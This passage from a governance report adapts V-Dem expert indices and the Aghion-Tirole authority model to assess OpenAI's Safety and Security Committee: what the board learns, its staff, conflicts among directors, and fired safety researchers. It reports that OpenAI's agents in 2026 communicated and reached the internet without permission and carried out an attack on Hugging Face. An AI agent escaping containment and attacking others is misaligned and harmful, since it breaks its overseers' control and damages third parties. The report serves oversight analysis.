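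For courts, V-Dem asks how often the government complies with important decisions of the highest court "with which it disagrees". The answers run from "never" to "always", and a separate question covers the other courts. The disagreement condition matches this report's definition of effective power. A government that obeys only the rulings it agrees with would get the lowest score, however many it obeyed.

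V-Dem measures the independence of the highest court by asking how often its decisions "merely reflect government wishes" in cases the government cares about. Coppedge and colleagues explain that a court that agrees with the government may still be independent, because the government may have persuaded it. The court is independent if the judges' own view of the case affects the result. Similarly, whether a safety committee that has approved every launch so far is independent depends on whether its own view affects the decision.

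For several questions about heads of government, experts must ignore both what the law provides and whether anyone has ever used the power in question. In one, they judge whether a head of government who tried to veto a law would be likely to succeed. They can therefore give a high score to a veto power that nobody has ever used.

### Correcting for strict and lenient experts

V-Dem aims for at least five experts for each question, country and year. In the 2026 edition it recruited an average of 5.1 for each country and group of questions. At least three in five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country they rate, and V-Dem rejects people with close ties to parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some could be in danger at home. They work separately and rate their confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 100.

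Two experts can agree about a country and still give different answers, because one person's "likely" is another's "as likely as not". V-Dem deals with this through item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring tests. The model assumes that each country has a true level that nobody observes directly, and that each expert has personal thresholds for moving from one answer to the next. In simplified form, the probability that an expert picks a certain answer or a higher one is

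P = Φ((z − t) / s)

Here z is the country's true level, t is the level at which this expert switches to that answer, and s measures how erratic the expert is. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a country's true level on investigations is 0.5. A lenient expert switches to "likely" at 0.2 and a strict one at 0.9, and s is 0.5 for both. The lenient expert has a 73 percent chance of answering "likely" or higher, and the strict expert has a 21 percent chance. If the lenient expert answers "likely" and the strict one "as likely as not", their answers don't conflict, because both fit a level between 0.2 and 0.9.

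The model must estimate the thresholds from the data, which is difficult if each expert rates only one country, because a low score might come from either a strict expert or a weak parliament. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate more than one country, and between 600 and 700 have done so. Because they apply the same personal standard to each country, their ratings help make the scales of experts who have no country in common comparable.

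V-Dem also uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone who reads a vignette has the same facts, so differences in their answers reveal differences in their standards. If one expert rates five invented parliaments lower than everyone else does, the model treats that expert as strict and adjusts their ratings of real parliaments upwards. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic.

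These corrections rely partly on the assumption that experts' thresholds do not differ too widely, because V-Dem's tests found that even its large group of multi-country experts was not enough to make countries fully comparable. V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate that contains 68 percent of the probability. A wide range means that the experts disagreed or that few answered.

### From answers to an index of constraints

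V-Dem combines these estimates into two indices of how far other institutions constrain the executive, each running from 0 to 1. The legislative index has four indicators, one of which covers bodies outside the legislature, such as an ombudsman or a general prosecutor. The judicial index has five indicators, which cover compliance with courts, the independence of judges and the executive's respect for the constitution.

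To combine its indicators, V-Dem uses factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quality that would explain why countries that score high on one indicator tend to score high on the others. An indicator that moves closely with the rest gets more weight. The figure V-Dem (2026) publishes beside each indicator is its unexplained variance, the part of its variation that the others do not share, so a low figure marks an influential indicator. This figure is easy to mistake for a loading, which measures how strongly an indicator is tied to the underlying quality.

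| Index | Indicator | Unexplained variance | Approximate loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Legislature investigates in practice | 0.274 | 0.85 |
| Legislative | Other bodies investigate the executive | 0.372 | 0.79 |
| Legislative | Opposition parties can exercise oversight | 0.439 | 0.75 |
| Legislative | Legislature questions officials in practice | 0.523 | 0.69 |
| Judicial | Government complies with other courts | 0.335 | 0.82 |
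| Judicial | Government complies with the highest court | 0.338 | 0.81 |
| Judicial | Lower courts are independent | 0.397 | 0.78 |
| Judicial | Highest court is independent | 0.407 | 0.77 |
| Judicial | Executive respects the constitution | 0.549 | 0.67 |

We calculated each loading in the last column from V-Dem's published figures, as the square root of one minus the unexplained variance. This conversion is valid if the indicators are on a standard scale. It would fail for one of V-Dem's other indices, because two of its published figures for unexplained variance are above 1.

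Routine questioning matters least in the legislative index, though a reader who mistook the published figures for loadings would conclude that it matters most. A standard formula for factor scores divides each loading by the unexplained variance. Under this formula, the question on investigations carries more than twice the weight of the one on routine questioning. In the judicial index, the two questions about compliance carry about half the total weight.

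These weights describe how institutions vary together across countries, not how important each power is. Many weak parliaments hold question sessions, so the fact that a parliament questions ministers is little evidence of its strength. But a parliament that could not question anyone would find it hard to investigate. The weights are therefore a poor guide to which of a safety board's powers deserves the most protection.

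### The same constitution with a lower score

The United States shows how much practice can change while the legal text stays the same. According to the Pew Research Center, the country used to score at least 0.80 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which combines elections with limits on the executive. It has scored below 0.80 since 2017, and its 2025 score of 0.57 was its lowest since 1965. The indices of legislative and judicial constraints fell to their lowest levels in more than a century.

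Legislative constraints in the United States fell most, losing a third of their value, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Nobody amended the US Constitution in 2025, so an index of constitutional texts would have shown no change. Congress kept its power to summon officials, refuse funding and impeach the president, but V-Dem's experts judged that it had become much less likely to use such powers against him.

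V-Dem's experts rate elections only when they take place, so the 2025 figures still include ratings of the 2024 election. V-Dem points out that this limits how far the score could move in one year. The biggest drops were in areas that experts rate every year, mainly constraints on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression.

Denmark, by contrast, has long been at or near the top of the index, and scored about 0.88 for 2024 in the previous edition. V-Dem's *Download the data* warns against comparing values from different editions, as this comparison does, because each edition re-estimates the whole series. But the two countries differ by about 0.3, which is probably far too much for re-estimation to explain.

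The American score may have fallen because members of Congress agreed with the president, whose party controlled both houses in 2025, and not because Congress lost power. V-Dem asks only how likely an unfavourable investigation would be, so a legislature that is unwilling to investigate scores as low as one that is unable to. A score for a safety board would have the same ambiguity.

### What comparisons of law and practice have found

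Feld and Voigt compared their two indices with economic growth. Countries whose courts were independent in practice grew faster, while independence in law had no clear connection with growth. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (2015), which they wrote with Jerg Gutmann, found the same pattern in newer data. The benefit of independence in practice depended on a country's other institutions, but not on how rich it was at the start.

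These results show that the legal and practical indices measure different things. They are weaker evidence about cause, because growth may help a country pay for good courts, or a cautious government may produce both growth and independent judges. Feld and Voigt's use of recorded events, such as dismissals of judges, reduces the risk that experts will assume a country's courts work well because they know the country is prosperous.

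Julio Ríos-Figueroa and Jeffrey Staton compared 13 measures of judicial independence in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (2014). The measures of practice mostly agreed with each other. The legal measures had little connection with them and did not agree well with each other. The agreement among the measures of practice is reassuring, but experts who read the same news could share the same mistakes.

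Ríos-Figueroa and Staton also separated two meanings of independence. A court has autonomy if its judges decide according to their own views, and influence if others carry out its decisions. A court can have autonomy without influence, as when honest judges issue rulings that the government ignores. V-Dem asks about the two separately before combining them. Similarly, choosing independent members for a safety committee does not ensure that engineers will carry out its order to halt a launch.

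Legal texts can still matter. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), tested the six constitutional protections separately instead of adding them up. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges were associated with greater independence in practice, and they worked in combination. If the president can dismiss judges without anyone else's approval, even those chosen by several bodies are vulnerable, and rules that make dismissal hard do not prevent the president from appointing a loyal friend.

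The effect was strongest in authoritarian states and where other institutions checked the executive. The result for authoritarian states is surprising, since one would expect rulers there to ignore the law. One possible reason is that custom and public opinion also protect courts in established democracies, so the legal text adds less protection there.

For an AI company, this finding suggests that the rules for choosing and removing an overseer's members deserve more attention than a general statement that the overseer is independent. It also suggests reading the two rules together. Anthropic's trustees gain independence by electing their successors, but their one-year terms may reduce it. However, the evidence comes from courts, and nobody knows whether the same rules matter most in a company.

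In *Judicial Independence: Why Does De Facto Diverge from De Jure?* (2023), Bernd Hayo and Stefan Voigt examined data from 1950 to 2018 and found that courts are very often more independent in law than in practice. A constitution that establishes strong courts may reassure investors and foreign governments even if the ruling party has no intention of obeying the judges. A company has a similar reason to announce a powerful safety board even if it does not intend to follow the board's decisions.

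Legal powers may also come first and take effect later. In *The Accountability Sequence* (2017), Valeriya Mechkova, Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg studied the order in which countries develop limits on their governments. Vigorous parliaments and independent high courts appeared late, after progress in many other areas. A new safety board with strong rights and little influence may therefore gain influence over time or remain weak, and its rights alone can't show which will happen.

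### Can the two scores be subtracted?

Legal and practice scores have different units, even when both run from 0 to 1. A legal score of 0.8 might mean that a constitution contains eight of ten listed protections, while a practice score of 0.8 gives a country's position between the least and the most constrained governments in the data. Subtracting one score from the other can therefore give zero even when practice doesn't match the law.

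The choice of scale can change which country appears to have the larger gap between law and practice. Suppose Country A scores 0.80 on law and 0.70 on practice, a gap of 0.10, and Country B scores 0.50 and 0.42, a smaller gap of 0.08. If another researcher squares the practice scores, the countries stay in the same order, but A's practice score becomes 0.49 and B's becomes about 0.18. The gaps are now 0.31 and 0.32, so B's is larger.

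Only the spacing of the practice scale has changed, and events in both countries are the same. V-Dem raises the same problem with its experts' original answers. The step from "not really" to "somewhat" need not be as large as the step from "almost" to "peaceful", so a researcher can't subtract one answer from another. V-Dem's model converts the answers into estimates on an even scale, but those estimates still aren't in the same units as a count of clauses.

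Some researchers rescale each index around its own average. Roughly half the countries will then usually score above average on each index, however good or bad the world's courts are. A country's law could appear "ahead of" its practice merely because its practice was further below the world average than its law was. Claims about how common such gaps are, including Hayo and Voigt's, therefore depend partly on how the researcher aligned the scales.

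Researchers have several ways around this. They can test whether countries with stronger laws also have stronger practice, as Melton and Ginsburg did, which doesn't require subtracting one score from the other. They can follow one country over time and check whether practice worsened while the law stayed the same. Or they can ask matching questions about law and practice with the same answer options, such as "May the committee halt a release?" and "If it tried to, would the release stop?" Matching questions don't produce perfect units either, but a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second is an easily recognised gap.

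Matching questions also show which of a safety board's powers has failed, whereas a total gap of 0.3 might come from missing information, from managers who ignore orders, or from a small weakness in every area.

### Bias, and practice inferred from outcomes

Expert scores may also reflect the experts' mood. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings with facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The facts showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy, although expert ratings had fallen. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of frequent news stories about democratic decline.

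V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one strict expert by comparing that expert with the others. The correction is much harder if nearly all of them become stricter in the same year, because there is no steady group to compare them with. Repeating the same vignettes over many years could reveal this shift.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in 2024 that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts. They also argued that easily counted facts miss a lot. A ruler can weaken a court without dismissing anyone, or win an unfair election without cancelling it. The reply is persuasive that counts alone aren't enough, though it comes from the people who produce the ratings.

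V-Dem has tested whether experts' age, sex, education and opinions predict their scores. The only consistent pattern was that experts rate their own countries more harshly. That may be bias, or they may know about problems that foreigners miss. V-Dem also compared its index of electoral democracy with two older ones and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.90. It admits the comparison has limited value because it has doubts about the older indices.

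Measures of practice also often rely on outcomes with more than one explanation. If no judge has been dismissed from a court, the court may be secure, or it may be so obedient that the president has no reason to dismiss anyone. Feld and Voigt's index would give both courts a good score for removals. Its other items, such as whether the government carries out the court's rulings, don't fully solve the problem, because an obedient court issues few rulings that the government would want to ignore.

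V-Dem partly addresses the lack of observed conflicts by asking experts what would happen in one. But if a country has had no open conflict for decades, the experts are making an informed guess, so the confidence ratings and the range around the estimate matter as much as the score.

### Which questions carry over to an AI company

No widely used index compares the formal powers of an AI developer's overseers, such as its board, with their influence in practice. The closest is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but its expert panel grades companies on their safety conduct in general.

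Many of V-Dem's questions need only small changes for this purpose.

| V-Dem's question about a country | Version for a safety board | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the legislature routinely question officials? | Does the board routinely question the staff who test models? | Meetings are private |
| Would it investigate wrongdoing and reach an unfavourable conclusion? | If managers broke the safety framework, would the board investigate and reach an unfavourable conclusion? | The conclusion may also be private |
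| Would another body investigate? | Would a regulator or attorney general investigate? | Few; public records exist |
| Does the government comply with rulings it dislikes? | Do managers carry out board decisions they dislike? | Few known disagreements |
| Do the highest court's decisions merely reflect government wishes? | Do the board's decisions merely reflect the chief executive's wishes? | Outsiders rarely learn the board's reasons |
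| From whom does the head of government customarily seek approval? | Whose approval does the chief executive customarily seek before a launch? | Custom may differ from the published procedure |
| Does the legislature control its own money? | Does the board control its own budget? | Companies seldom publish it |
| Did anyone remove judges arbitrarily or add judges for political reasons? | Did anyone force out board members or add loyal ones? | Departures are public, motives less so |
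| Can opposition parties investigate against the ruling party's wishes? | No direct equivalent | A board has no organised opposition |

The question about removals is the easiest to answer from public facts. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. After he returned, three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. If most of the judges who had ruled against a president left the court after he returned to office, V-Dem's experts would at least ask whether the departures were arbitrary. The OpenAI directors left as part of a negotiated settlement, so their departures were not necessarily arbitrary.

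V-Dem's questions about elections, voting rights and party bans do not apply to AI developers, because nobody expects the public to elect the members of a safety committee. The remaining questions measure only whether someone can constrain a company's executive, so a high score does not mean that the company is democratic.

V-Dem's statistical model is poorly suited to rating AI companies. For a question with five possible answers, the model estimates four thresholds and a level of reliability for each expert. An expert who rated six companies once would give it only six answers from which to estimate those five numbers. Six companies are also far too few for factor analysis to show which powers tend to occur together.

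There are so few frontier developers that one expert could rate them all, whereas few people know enough to rate parliaments in 182 countries. If every expert rates every company, a strict expert will be strict with all of them, so the companies' ranking is less likely to depend on who rated which one. The experts could start by rating the same invented cases, and the index could publish each expert's answers beside the average. Readers would then see disagreements that a statistical model could not resolve with so little data.

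Dates need more care when scoring developers than when scoring countries. V-Dem's yearly scores are averages weighted by the number of days each score applied. OpenAI signed its memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, so the new powers applied for only 66 days of that year. If the SSC's formal power rose from 1 to 3 on some scale that day, the yearly score would be about 1.4, which doesn't describe the committee's power at any point in the year. Separate scores for the periods before and after each change would avoid this.

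Secrecy is a harder problem because an expert on the SSC has to rely on company statements, leaks and occasional testimony, whereas an expert on a parliament can read its debates, reports and votes. Current and former employees know the most, but they may own shares or have left after a quarrel. V-Dem's rule against close ties would exclude many of them, and its promise to keep experts anonymous would be hard to honor when only a handful of people attended the meetings.

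Excluding all insiders would leave experts who knew little more than someone who follows the news. It might be better to collect facts from insiders and judgements from outsiders, and to record everyone's financial interests. A former employee could report when the committee received a test result, and an expert with no stake in the company could judge whether that was early enough. Missing facts should stay recorded as "unknown", as with written powers.

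Company boards lack an opposition party, which matters because opposition politicians may win the next election by exposing wrongdoing. Board members usually gain nothing by embarrassing the chief executive, and they may lose their seats. At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and those chosen by the other shareholders could disagree, but neither group takes power by proving the other wrong. A useful substitute for V-Dem's question would be whether a minority of the board can demand documents, question staff and hire its own expert over the majority's objection. With these powers, a single director who doubted a test could look into it without first persuading colleagues who wanted the launch.

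## Checking whether a safety board is informed, staffed and independent

A safety board with strong written powers still needs to know enough about a launch to object to it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to explain how someone with the full right to decide can end up approving whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes.

### How management can decide without the right to decide

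In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. Their example is a board of directors and its management. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and actual control over the decision "real authority", which are close to formal and effective power.

At first the options look alike, although at least one would be very bad for each side. The principal can also choose to do nothing. Both sides then investigate, at a cost. The principal learns everything about the options with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because on average it serves her better than doing nothing or choosing blindly. Her expected payoff is

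EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is her gain from her favourite option, α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is the burden of her own investigation.

Suppose a safety board has the right to decide on twelve releases. Managers always know the risks (e = 1), and the board learns them for itself in one release in four (E = 0.25). The board decides three releases using its own knowledge and follows management on the other nine. In a simple version of the model, α is also the chance that both sides prefer the same option. If α is two-thirds, the board would have agreed with management on six of those nine releases even if it had known the risks. On the other three, it approves a plan that it would have rejected.

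| How often the board learns the risks itself | Releases the board decides | Releases management in effect decides | Approvals the board would have refused if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| One in four | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Half | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Three in four | 9 | 3 | 1 |

With E at one in four, the board gets the outcome it wants in nine of twelve releases but controls the outcome in only three. An outsider who judged the board by outcomes would think it much stronger than it is.

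Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give the agent more real authority. One is overload, because a principal with many decisions to supervise can't study each one. Another is urgency. They point out that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate. Control also weakens when several superiors must agree before they can intervene.

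Getting more information also has drawbacks. In the model, the agent's reward for extra investigation is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that the principal will follow the advice. If the board raises E from a quarter to a half, that reward falls by a third. The agent may also share less with a principal whose goals differ, for fear of being overruled. A safety framework that requires certain tests reduces the first problem. A board can reduce the second by getting the raw results itself instead of relying on what managers volunteer.

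### Where the model may not fit a safety board

In the model, the uninformed principal approves the agent's proposals because they are good for her on average. A safety board may not be able to assume this. Suppose it values a safe launch at 1, a dangerous one at −20, and a refusal at 0. It should then approve without information only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A board that believes the danger is greater should refuse any release it does not understand, so an uninformed board will approve automatically only if it considers approval the safer default.

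The model also assumes that the principal has either all the relevant information or none. A real board usually has some of it, which may help it ask a good question or may give it false confidence. In the model, the principal can always reverse the agent's decision, but a real executive may resist an order. If that happens, the board has even less effective power than the twelve releases suggest.

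Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the agent does not respond to financial incentives, but they note that a share of the profits would bring the agent's interests closer to those of a principal who wants profit. Shares in an AI company may instead move managers' interests further from those of an overseer who wants safety.

Finally, the basic model covers a single decision, whereas Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, study a boss and a subordinate who deal with each other repeatedly. In one version, the boss knows only how past projects turned out and must approve or veto the next one. A safety board could similarly trust managers until a release goes badly, then refuse the next one. This could work for frequent, moderate harms. It is much less useful for a rare catastrophe, because a good record on weaker models is little evidence about a stronger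 one, and the first failure may be the catastrophe the board was meant to prevent.

The model gives reasons to check whether a real company's safety board has access to test results, its own staff and independence from management. Access raises E, and staff make E easier to raise. Independence affects what the board does with the information, since directors who share management's interests may approve a launch even when they fully understand it.

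### What OpenAI's earlier board was told

A company can have a safety review without its directors knowing whether the review took place, as OpenAI did before it created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. This deployment was one of the warning signs that led the nonprofit's directors to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

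Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts that Altman told the board the joint body had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of those directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

Futurism's *Under Oath* reports a similar case. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman had wrongly told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. This may have been an honest mistake, but if a chief technology officer could be misinformed about whether a review was necessary, part-time directors were in a worse position to find out.

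The directors also learned late about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 interview that they found out about it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Natasha McCauley, who also voted to dismiss Altman, said that the nonprofit structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

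These witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their vote, Murati runs another AI company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But not all of Murati's evidence favoured Musk. Khaleej Times reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her support for Altman makes her account of the missed review more credible.

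David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, said a board could not accept a release without a safety review, even if the model proved safe. Piedmont Exedra explains that his opinion assumed the facts Musk's side hoped to prove about GPT-4 Turbo. The jury never decided those facts, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

OpenAI gave its main answer in March 2024, when it summarised an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had caused Altman's dismissal, and that his conduct did not require his removal. This explains why the board acted but does not show that it had received accurate information, since directors would be expected to lose trust if they doubted what they were told.

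The testimony is good evidence that information can fail to reach OpenAI's board, but most of the directors have since been replaced, so this may no longer happen.

### Who knew about the containment failures in 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more recent test. Readers can reconstruct who knew about the problem and when from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

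| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | Agents had communicated and reached the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call staff | A monitoring alert pointed to agents in a test; the staff decided not to stop it |
| 5 July | Leaders of a security response | Something was wrong with an internal service, but not the significance of what the team had seen in May |
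| 16 July | Hugging Face, then the public | Someone had broken into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI's own systems showed unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's role, and that the SSC would oversee the review |

The SSC first appears in the public timeline on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and SSC oversight. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier containment failures. The committee may have received no warning, or received one and judged it minor.

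OpenAI's account makes the second possibility easy to believe. The leaders handling the problem on 5 July did not understand the importance of what colleagues had noticed more than a month earlier. If the warning had not reached those leaders, it had probably not reached the company's directors either. In that case, the SSC chair's right to see what the directors see could not have helped him. This is an inference from how the company handled the warning, and an email to the committee in June could prove it wrong.

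In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens if neither side is informed, but at OpenAI the tests continued while the people in charge did not understand the danger. A safety board has the least power when an activity continues by default and even managers don't know there is anything to report.

OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes address the delay between the first warning and the response, but the announcement does not include a rule on when staff must inform the SSC. An observer would need that rule to judge the committee's access to information.

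The SSC's role in the review gives it access to the facts after the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to publish the technical findings once the review was complete, and the company published them in August. But if the SSC had ignored a warning or failed to ask for one, the review should also have covered the committee's own conduct, and someone outside it would need to examine that part.

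### Whether the committee has its own staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and had not appointed a chief executive. The hires it announced were mainly for grants and general operations.

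Suppose a committee has five members who each work ten hours a month, or 600 hours a year in total. California's lawsuit refers to about 80 incidents at OpenAI. If one member spent five hours examining each incident, that would take 400 hours, leaving a third of the committee's time for everything else, including reading reports on new models. A small staff could sort the incidents first and bring the serious ones to the members.

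Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". It is reasonable for the company to run the safety experiments, since it has the researchers and the computers. But an overseer still needs people who can evaluate those experiments critically, and Taylor's description does not include that role.

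Paragraph 13 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General should make it easier to staff the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because it entitles the nonprofit to staff and resources from the company free of charge. The contract that implements the paragraph is not public, and neither is any figure for what the company has provided. The SSC may therefore get substantial help from company employees without outsiders knowing. Kolter testified that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review of a model, so someone must have been preparing answers for it.

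Borrowing the company's employees is a partial solution. A company engineer can explain a test to the committee well, but the managers whose decision the committee is reviewing set that engineer's pay and next assignment. The nonprofit could hire its own experts instead, and money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ten technical experts at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, or 1 percent of the $1 billion that the nonprofit planned in March to spend over the following year.

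The SSC also depends on how many safety specialists the company employs. Rosie Campbell testified that she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, the AGI Readiness Team, which had studied the risks of highly capable AI. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell did not find one that let her continue the work, and she left.

The status of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, is similarly disputed. The *Financial Times* wrote that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI insisted that it remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* counts it among four dissolved safety teams.

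A safety team's work can continue after a reorganisation, and a company may spread safety specialists across product groups so that they can influence decisions earlier. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February as head of preparedness, according to TechCrunch. An overseer can usefully check whether the same number of people still perform the same assessments, and whether one of them is clearly responsible for telling the SSC about a bad result.

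### Whether the directors are independent

OpenAI's nonprofit had eleven directors after it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. Nine of them also sit on the company's board, so they oversee a company that they also direct. The exceptions are Christiano and Kolter. The nonprofit was required to have a second director who is not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

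This overlap could matter if the SSC halted a release that the company's directors wanted. A board can normally overrule or change its own committee. If the dispute went to the full nonprofit board, the nine shared directors could outvote Kolter and Christiano even if both supported the halt. The law would still require the nine to serve the mission, but they would be judging a dispute between the SSC and the company's board, on which they also sit.

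Some overlap between the nonprofit and company boards may be useful, because directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans and may hear of a dangerous project sooner. A nonprofit board entirely of outsiders could be fully independent but learn very little. OpenAI's agreements deal with this tension through annual training on directors' duties to each organisation and observer seats for directors who serve only the nonprofit. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano received both an observer seat and a place on the SSC.

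Christiano brings technical knowledge and a willingness to criticise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. Campbell had complained that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced, and Christiano's appointment partly addresses that complaint. He also has earlier ties to the company, having worked there from 2017 to 2021.

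He wrote that other members of the SSC took the issues seriously, but asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible for his own appointment too. A well-qualified member makes the committee more likely to understand a test, but only if the committee receives it and he has the time.

Several other directors have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten who served before Christiano arrived:

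- Sam Altman, the chief executive, has investments in companies that deal with OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform, Poe, is a large customer.
- David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, a customer.
- Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, also a customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

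A bank that buys an AI developer's models has good reason to want them to be reliable and secure, but its chief executive may also want new models early and on good terms, and may hesitate to anger a supplier. D'Angelo's case is the most relevant because OpenAI named him as a member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he, Altman and Greg Brockman held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

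OpenAI can reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, so most of the board is independent in a narrow sense. Its agreements with the states require an independent majority and let the board judge whether an outside interest compromises a director. This is common in companies, but it means the directors judge one another's independence. To test how well this works, an observer would need to know who left the room when the board discussed a launch or contract that affected a director's firm.

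### Whether employees can safely inform the board

Directors often learn about a problem because an employee decides to tell them, so how a company treats employees who speak up affects what its board knows. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three then wrote to the SSC and two other oversight groups.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publish details of the violations.

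Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company was developing the rules for that work as it went along. He also said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR.

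Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. He wrote that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove the access but it failed to, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information about new model designs to the press.

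Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee may break a rule in good faith. The researchers may also have described only the conduct they could defend. Copies of the policies, the dates employees received them, and how OpenAI treated others who did similar things would be much better evidence than either side's description.

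Even if OpenAI enforced a valid rule, the dismissals could reduce the information that reaches the SSC, because employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs without a public explanation might become more cautious. The researchers reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, though people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. Their letter also mentions that 394 employees had signed a petition about slowing the pace of frontier AI, which is some evidence of an open culture before the dismissals. A later survey or a change in the number of internal reports would show whether that culture had survived.

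The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside evaluators, according to ITPro. But Apollo Research, another of the four, may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

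OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak with more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Prior approval can protect trade secrets, but it also lets management see who wants to talk, which may discourage the employee with the most to report. These limits apply to outside evaluators. The SSC may have freer access to staff, though an employee who notices the limits may not know that.

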